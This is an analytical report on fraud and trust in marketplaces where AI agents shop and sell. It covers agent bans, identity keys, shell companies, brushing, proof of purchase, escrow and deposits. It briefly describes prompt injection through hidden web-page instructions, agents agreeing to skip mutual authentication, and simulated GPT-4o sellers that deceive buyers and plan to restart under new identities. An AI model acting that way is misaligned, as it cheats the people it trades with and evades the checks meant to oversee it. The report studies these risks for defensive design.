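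Other marketplaces have made different choices. Amazon asked Meta to remove it from the Muse assistant, then blocked Muse in September, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It relied on its terms of use because Muse had no name of its own that a robots.txt file could list, according to Manic (2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot (2026, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*). Target allows agents in some cases, and Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to them. Depop will restrict agents in the United States from 1 January 2027 (Morton, 2026, *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver*).

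Marketplaces have practical reasons to be cautious. For example, on The RealReal, a site for secondhand designer goods, Muse could keep other shoppers from buying a product by repeatedly adding it to a user's cart.

Banning AI agents gives honest ones a reason to hide. If a customer's agent can use a site only by posing as a browser, the site can't use the disguise to tell cheats from customers. Chan and colleagues recommend that services admit agents without identifiers but limit how often they can act. Honest agents would then benefit from identifying themselves.

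### Stolen keys

A signature proves that someone used a particular key. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a signature doesn't show who is operating the agent or what code it is running. The paper proposes combining a biometric check on the operator with a cryptographic proof that the agent is running the approved program.

A simpler defence is to limit what each key can do. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that an agent delegating a task can never pass on more permission than it has, and that users can revoke permissions at any time. It also recommends time limits. A thief who steals the key that Priya's agent uses for the lamp should, at most, be able to buy a desk lamp for $40 before Friday.

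These limits don't protect a reputation. An agent that sells services uses the same key for years to keep its ratings, and a thief who copies the key gets the whole record. The thief can then cheat customers until complaints lower the ratings, and the honest operator has to either keep the damaged record or start again with a new key and no record.

An attacker may not need the agent's key, because a web page can contain hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. The agent will then sign whatever the attacker wants with its own valid key. *AI Identity* concludes that valid credentials are necessary but not sufficient evidence that an agent is acting for the right person. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an experiment in which agents that were supposed to authenticate each other occasionally agreed to skip the step. The experiment supports AP2's rule that ordinary code has to do the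 checking.

### Shell companies

Personhood credentials can't limit how many companies one person owns. Suppose registering a company costs $100. For $800, Dana could form eight, give each an agent and have all eight agents praise her lamp. An extra half star brings her at most $54 a month from human shoppers, so she would need at least fifteen months to recover the cost. If buying agents doubled her sales, bringing in an extra $1,200 a month, she would recover it in under a month. A broker could also use the same eight companies to praise hundreds of sellers.

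To stop this, a marketplace would have to trace each company to its owners and count the owners. Johnny Ayers argues more generally in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034* that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as that of the person or organisation behind it. Ayers runs Socure, which sells identity checks, but Douceur's proof leads to much the same conclusion.

Ownership checks would burden honest small firms, and they are weakest where company records are secret. A marketplace could avoid these checks by letting companies buy but not vote in consumer ratings.

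### Agents without a label

Chan and colleagues' scheme mostly relies on the company that runs an AI system to attach the identifier. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run an agent on their own computer. That agent has no identifier unless the user attaches one. For such agents, Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites.

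Such a service would keep honest hobbyists from being shut out, but it wouldn't limit Sybils. A website certificate shows that the holder controls a web address, which is closer to evidence of continuity than of accountability. If agents could get identifiers as easily, one person could request thousands. A dishonest user could also send no identifier, or lend a good one to someone else's agent. Even if the company cooperated, users could hide the link between an agent and its helpers by copying text from one session into another.

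### Gatekeepers

If unlabelled agents can do little, whoever approves labels has power over who can trade. Under Visa's protocol, merchants check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. AP2 lets merchants rely on a list of trusted agent providers. Shops might refuse to serve a small developer's honest agent because the developer is missing from such lists.

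South and colleagues warn that a login service that handles every sign-in could be used for surveillance, because it can see where each agent goes. Credentials that an agent carries and presents itself would reduce this risk, because a shop can check the issuer's signature without contacting a login service. Chan and colleagues write that shops could also record identifiers and track agents across sites, as advertisers do with cookies, and that companies could use the information to rank users and refuse service to some of them.

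Marketplaces may be the strongest gatekeepers. Amazon blocks other companies' agents but has tested its own, "Buy For Me", which offers products from other shops' websites inside the Amazon app. Some small businesses say it uses their product data without consent. Bishop describes the Muse dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the shopping.

That fight could affect how much fake ratings matter. In Gandhi and colleagues' simulations, Amazon earned the most when fake reviews were common and shoppers believed them. An independent buying agent could compare reviews across sites and ignore the suspicious ones, which would help Priya but might cost the marketplace some revenue. If only the marketplace's own agent can enter, she has to rely on a company with mixed incentives to judge its own reviews. Banning outside agents keeps out some bots,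 but also software that could check the marketplace's ratings for her.

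## Proof of purchase, provenance and guarantees

Even if a marketplace knows who runs an account, it needs provenance to tell whether that person bought the product they reviewed. Provenance is checkable evidence of where a review, product claim or transaction came from. The table lists five kinds, roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | What it proves | Cost to honest people | How a cheat gets it |
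|---|---|---|---|
| Verified-purchase label | An account on this site ordered this product | Almost nothing, but people who got the lamp as a gift or bought it elsewhere don't qualify | Refund a hired reviewer, or place the order oneself |
| Payment receipt | This card or wallet paid this seller this amount | Some privacy | Pay one's own second wallet |
| Signed task record | These two keys agreed on this job and this result | Keeping records and showing some of the work to others | Sign as both customer and provider |
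| Signed photo or video | This device or program made the file, and nobody has changed it since | A device that supports signing, and some privacy | Photograph one real lamp for eight false customers |
| Hardware attestation | This software ran on this chip | Special hardware | Run approved software under many names, or break the chip's protection |

### The verified-purchase label

A marketplace adds a "verified purchase" label when its own records show that the reviewer's account ordered the product. The hired Amazon reviewers had this label, although He et al. note that many had never used the product or even opened the box.

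For *The Fault in the Stars*, Oak and Shafiq (2021) posed as buyers in Facebook groups, obtained a list of about 1,600 products whose sellers wanted paid reviews, and surveyed 38 brokers and 36 reviewers. The reviewers were ordinary customers who also bought things for themselves. Brokers told them to find the product by keyword instead of following a link, look at similar products for at least a minute, and avoid gift cards. One reviewer waited until the return period had ended before posting, so that Amazon wouldn't suspect a refund. In six weeks Amazon removed 20 of the 1,600 products, and about half of the products lost no reviews. An AI agent that controls an account could follow the same routine on every order.

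### Brushing

A seller can also get the label without recruiting a customer. In brushing, a seller places fake orders for its own products, or pays others to place them, and ships something so that the orders look real. *To Brush or Not to Brush*, an economics study of how search rankings encourage brushing, describes brushers who order with the merchant's money, receive empty parcels or worthless items, and write good reviews. It cites an estimate by an Alibaba vice president that 1.2 million merchants on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, faked 500 million orders worth 10 billion yuan in 2013. That is an average of about 420 orders per merchant and 20 yuan per order.

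According to Which?, some sellers use a stranger's details to place an order, send that person a cheap item, and post a review under their name. In a Which? survey of 1,839 people, 4% said their household had received an Amazon parcel that nobody there had ordered and no acquaintance had sent. That would be about 1.1 million British households, though some parcels may have had other causes. Because the stranger's address is real and differs from the seller's, a check for many accounts at one address would find nothing.

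The cost of a verified fake review depends on how much of the purchase price comes back to whoever paid it. The table shows this cost for Dana's $30 lamp, using the Amazon fees that He and colleagues report. It assumes that posting a lamp costs $5 and that a trinket costs $4 including postage.

| | Hired reviewer keeps the lamp | Dana posts the lamp to herself and resells it | Dana posts a trinket to a stranger |
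|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and postage | $18.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Marketplace commission (15%) | $4.50 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Sales tax (6.56%) | $1.97 | $1.97 | $1.97 |
| PayPal fee on the refund (2.9%) | $0.87 | – | – |
| Broker's commission | $4.42 | – | – |
| Total | $29.76 | $11.47 | $10.47 |

Dana earns $12 on a real sale, so she needs one extra sale to pay for a brushed review and three to pay for a hired one. If the marketplace still bans half of her accounts, two surviving reviews a month cost her about $43 by the cheapest method. That would use up most or all of the $30 to $54 that an extra half star brings her from human shoppers, but little of the $1,200 that buying agents might add.

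Commission and tax depend on the price, so Dana could cut the lamp's price to $10 for an hour and place her orders then. Each review would cost about $6.16. A marketplace could discourage this by giving less weight to reviews of cheaper purchases.

A fake order also adds to a product's sales count, which can lift it in the search results and bring real sales that lift it further. *To Brush or Not to Brush* uses a mathematical model to show that making these fake orders, known as brushing, more expensive can sometimes hurt shoppers. In the model, a popular and a less popular product compete for the top position, and looking at the lower one takes shoppers more effort. When brushing is cheap, the popular seller brushes so heavily that the less popular seller hardly tries. A higher cost can make the popular seller cut back, which gives the less popular seller a chance to reach the top by brushing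 more. More shoppers then buy the less popular product, even though it suits fewer of them. The model has only two sellers and leaves out the effect of false reviews on what shoppers believe, so it doesn't show that real crackdowns backfire.

### Receipts and signed records

Other sites can check a payment receipt, whereas a verified-purchase label relies on the marketplace's own records. The receipt can link a review to a particular payer, seller and amount. On a blockchain, though, a seller can pay its own wallets for little more than the network fee, so a receipt is useful only if a buyer reading the review has some reason to think the payer is independent.

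Few reviews of AI agents include a receipt. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for trade between AI agents, examined feedback on the first 10,000 agents registered under ERC-8004 on Ethereum. Of the files attached to that feedback, 219 were readable, and two of those cited a payment. Both payments were real, but one file named the wrong blockchain, and neither file identified the work the payment was for.

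The researchers also submitted eight test reviews to a local copy of the registry. Seven had missing or inconsistent links to the work or the payment, but the registry accepted all eight. A separate program that checked the links accepted only the correct one. Such a check places little burden on honest reviewers, but it can't detect when the reviewer and seller are the same person.

A signed task record also describes the job. Suppose a customer hires Dana's agent to sort a list of 5,000 addresses. The record could contain fingerprints of the original and sorted lists, the rule for accepting the work, and both parties' signatures. Anyone with the two lists could check that the fingerprints match and the order is right. If the job were to write an attractive description of a sofa, the signatures would prove only that the customer accepted the description.

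Bad work may still have an approved record. Sun and colleagues show that if a record contains an approval and a reference to the work, but no evidence linking the two, a good job and a bad one can leave identical records.

### Signed photos and attested software

C2PA is an industry coalition's standard for attaching a signed history to a photo, video or other file. The history can record which camera or program made the file and how people edited it. The signature covers a fingerprint of the contents, so software can detect later changes. If a marketplace accepted only photos signed by a camera, Dana could no longer attach AI-generated images of living rooms to her invented customers' reviews. But she could still photograph one lamp in eight corners of her house, or photograph a picture on a screen.

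A missing signature on a photo is weak evidence of fraud, since many phones don't add one and many websites strip it when they compress an image. Including a photo is also a poor sign that a review is honest. He and colleagues found that sellers encouraged hired reviewers to include photos, and that the reviews Amazon deleted were more likely to have photos than the ones it kept.

Hardware attestation can show which program a computer is running. Some processors have a protected area that signs a fingerprint of the program running inside it, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A customer who pays for work by an expensive AI model could use this to check that the seller didn't substitute a cheaper one. The seller often owns the computer, so the customer is relying on the chip to resist tampering by the seller.

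Sun and colleagues point out that the signed statement also has to cover the particular result. Otherwise a seller could show proof of one run and deliver the output of another. Attestation doesn't establish how much computing a job used, so a customer who pays by usage needs separate evidence for the bill. It also doesn't prove that the model performs as advertised once it has its tools and memory.

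Attestation could show that an approved buying agent wrote a review and that the seller did not edit it. But Dana could run eight copies of the approved agent, and each would produce valid evidence.

### A true record of a mistaken opinion

A review could have all five kinds of evidence and still be wrong. Suppose Priya really bought the lamp, paid with her own card, took a signed photo, and used attested software to write up her notes. She might call the lamp bright because her old one was dim, or because Dana had promised her $10. The evidence would be accurate in both cases, but it covers the purchase, the photo and the software, not how bright the lamp is.

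Sun and colleagues asked AI models to judge 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. By the study's standard, 48 were good and 72 were poor. The researchers knew which model made each judgement, but the judgements were often wrong. One model, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 of the 72 poor answers and failed to approve 19 of the 48 good ones. A smaller version approved 57 of the poor answers.

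Adding more judges didn't reliably help. When two models had to agree, they approved 17 of the poor answers. Adding a third model and deciding by majority vote raised the number to 34. These models were fairly small and the human ratings are opinions, so the error rates may not carry over to other judges.

### Escrow and its judge

Escrow can also make buyers less dependent on other people's reports, because someone holds the payment until the seller has delivered. A marketplace can hold the payment for a lamp until the buyer confirms that it arrived. For jobs between AI agents, ERC-8183, a draft blockchain standard, locks the customer's money in a contract and names an evaluator. The contract pays the provider if the evaluator approves the work and refunds the customer if the evaluator rejects it. If the evaluator never responds, the customer can reclaim the money after a deadline.

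Sun and colleagues tested this contract on jobs that required computing a document's fingerprint, which has only one correct value. They staged situations that included bad work, late work and silent evaluators. When the evaluator alone decided whether work was acceptable, the contract paid for all 12 incorrect submissions and only 8 of the 16 correct ones. An automatic check of the answer stopped all 12 wrong payments, but half of the correct submissions still went unpaid because only the evaluator could start the check. When providers could also start it, the contract paid for all 16 correct submissions. These staged tests show which failures are possible, but not how common they are.

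Work without a single correct answer needs an evaluator, whom attackers can try to corrupt. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists several ways to do this. A provider can bribe an evaluator or secretly act as one. An attacker can also register many evaluator identities so that jobs are likely to be assigned to one of them, which is a Sybil attack on the evaluation instead of the ratings.

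Evaluators could post bonds that they lose for approving bad work. Suppose a job needs t approvals, an evaluator who gives a false one has a chance q of losing a bond b, and the attacker would gain g. Bribing enough evaluators then costs at least t × q × b on average, so it doesn't pay if

b > g / (t × q)

If the gain is $300, the job needs three approvals, and half of false approvals lead to a penalty, each bond has to be more than $200. It may be impossible to prove that an approval of the sofa description was false. The chance of a penalty would then be close to zero, and no realistic bond would be large enough. Bonds also don't prevent honest evaluators from all making the same mistake, which an attacker may be able to cause for less money than bribes would take.

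### Deposits behind a claim

Sellers can post deposits too. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which copies of GPT-4o acted as the buyers and the sellers. Sellers chose whether to make a good or a poor product and how to describe it, and buyers learned its quality only after paying. An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a good product and $1 for a poor one. Passing off a poor product as good earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4.

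Some runs of the simulation used only ratings. In others, sellers could also back a listing with a deposit, which was $8 for a product described as good. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a false description and collect the deposit, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. By these figures, deception earns less than selling a good product honestly if more than a quarter of deceived buyers challenge the description.

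| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of deceptive sales fell from about 13% to 3%. Deposits were voluntary, so a seller could still deceive buyers who accepted a listing without one. When the researchers told sellers they were in a price war, deposits made little difference to deception (8.0 deceptive sales against 9.8), though buyers and sellers still did better with them. Deceptive sales were far fewer in all of these pressure tests, even with ratings alone, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting.

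Before acting, the sellers answered questions about their intentions. With ratings alone, all of them planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them, and 63% showed an intention to start again under a new identity. A deposit discourages both plans because a seller that cheats loses it even if it no longer needs its name. An experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which people bought from AI sellers, also supports deposits. Lei and colleagues report that honest sellers in that experiment earned more when sellers could stake money on their claims.

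In both experiments the buyer eventually learned the truth and the rules settled every challenge correctly. In real disputes someone has to decide who is right, which brings the same problems as escrow. The deposit also has to be larger when fewer buyers complain. If Dana gains $18 by taking an order for a $30 lamp and sending nothing, and half of her victims claim, the fraud is unprofitable only if each claim costs her more than $36.

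### Refunds, testing and liability

Refunds make false praise less profitable, even if the marketplace can't tell who wrote it. Suppose Dana's lamp is poor, half of the shoppers attracted by her false reviews return it, and each return costs her $10. An extra sale then earns her $1 on average instead of $12, and her monthly gain from the extra half star falls from $30–$54 to $2.50–$4.50. If the lamp is as good as the reviews suggest, few people return it. But some buyers will abuse refunds, and a seller who disappears pays nothing unless the marketplace has withheld some of the money. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay suggesting that protection enforced by the platform can leave a market better off than ratings alone.

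Independent testing replaces opinions about brightness with a measurement. If a laboratory test cost $600 and Dana sold 1,200 lamps a year, the test would add 50 cents to the cost of each lamp. The laboratory should buy the lamp from ordinary stock, because a seller could submit a better one than it ships. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that buying agents pay a fraction of a cent for each piece of verified product information, which would give testers an income from shoppers as well as sellers, though someone would still have to vouch for the tester.

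Platform liability makes the marketplace, which can see which accounts share a phone or an address, bear some of the loss. It also offsets some of whatever the marketplace gains from fake reviews. Existing rules are narrower. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, can make a marketplace liable for injury or damage from a defective product, for example if its listing leads shoppers to think the marketplace is the seller. The directive does not cover a lamp that is merely dimmer than its reviews suggest.

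Liability would also give marketplaces a reason to demand larger deposits and more documents from unknown sellers, so honest newcomers would bear part of the burden.

### The size of the transaction

Many of these protections have a fixed cost, which rules them out for small payments. According to *Bajillion* (2026), a proposal for processing very small payments, card networks charge about 3% plus 30 cents per transaction for their protections. Ramji and colleagues note that evaluators in escrow systems may have minimums such as $1, while the median x402 payment is one cent. The table also includes a human inspection at an assumed $60.

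| Protection | One-cent data request | $30 lamp | $3,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment, 3% plus 30 cents | 30 times the price | 4% | 3% |
| Escrow with a $1 evaluator | 100 times the price | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| Inspection for $60 | 6,000 times the price | Twice the price | 2% |

For the machine, inspection and escrow cost little compared with the possible loss. For the lamp, a refund through the card company or the marketplace makes more sense than an inspection, and a laboratory test is affordable because many buyers share the cost.

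For the data request, either the buyer or the seller may have to accept a small loss. Sun and colleagues staged failures in the software for x402 payments. When the service did the work before the payment settled, it went unpaid in both cases where settlement failed. When customers paid first, they lost their money in both cases where the service failed. An agent that loses a cent can stop buying from that provider.

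Spreading the cost of evaluation over many requests helps more. If a $1 evaluator checks one request in 1,000 at random, it adds a tenth of a cent to each one-cent request, or 10%. A provider that always sends worthless data collects about $10 on average before a check catches it. Cheating therefore loses money if the provider then forfeits a deposit of more than $10 and needs a new one to start again under another name. An honest provider eventually gets its deposit back, whereas Friedman and Resnick's entry fee is not refunded. The scheme works only if a $1 check can identify worthless data and a bad answer costs the buyer no more than the one cent it paid. A buyer that acts on a wrong price or a malicious instruction could lose far more than the deposit covers.
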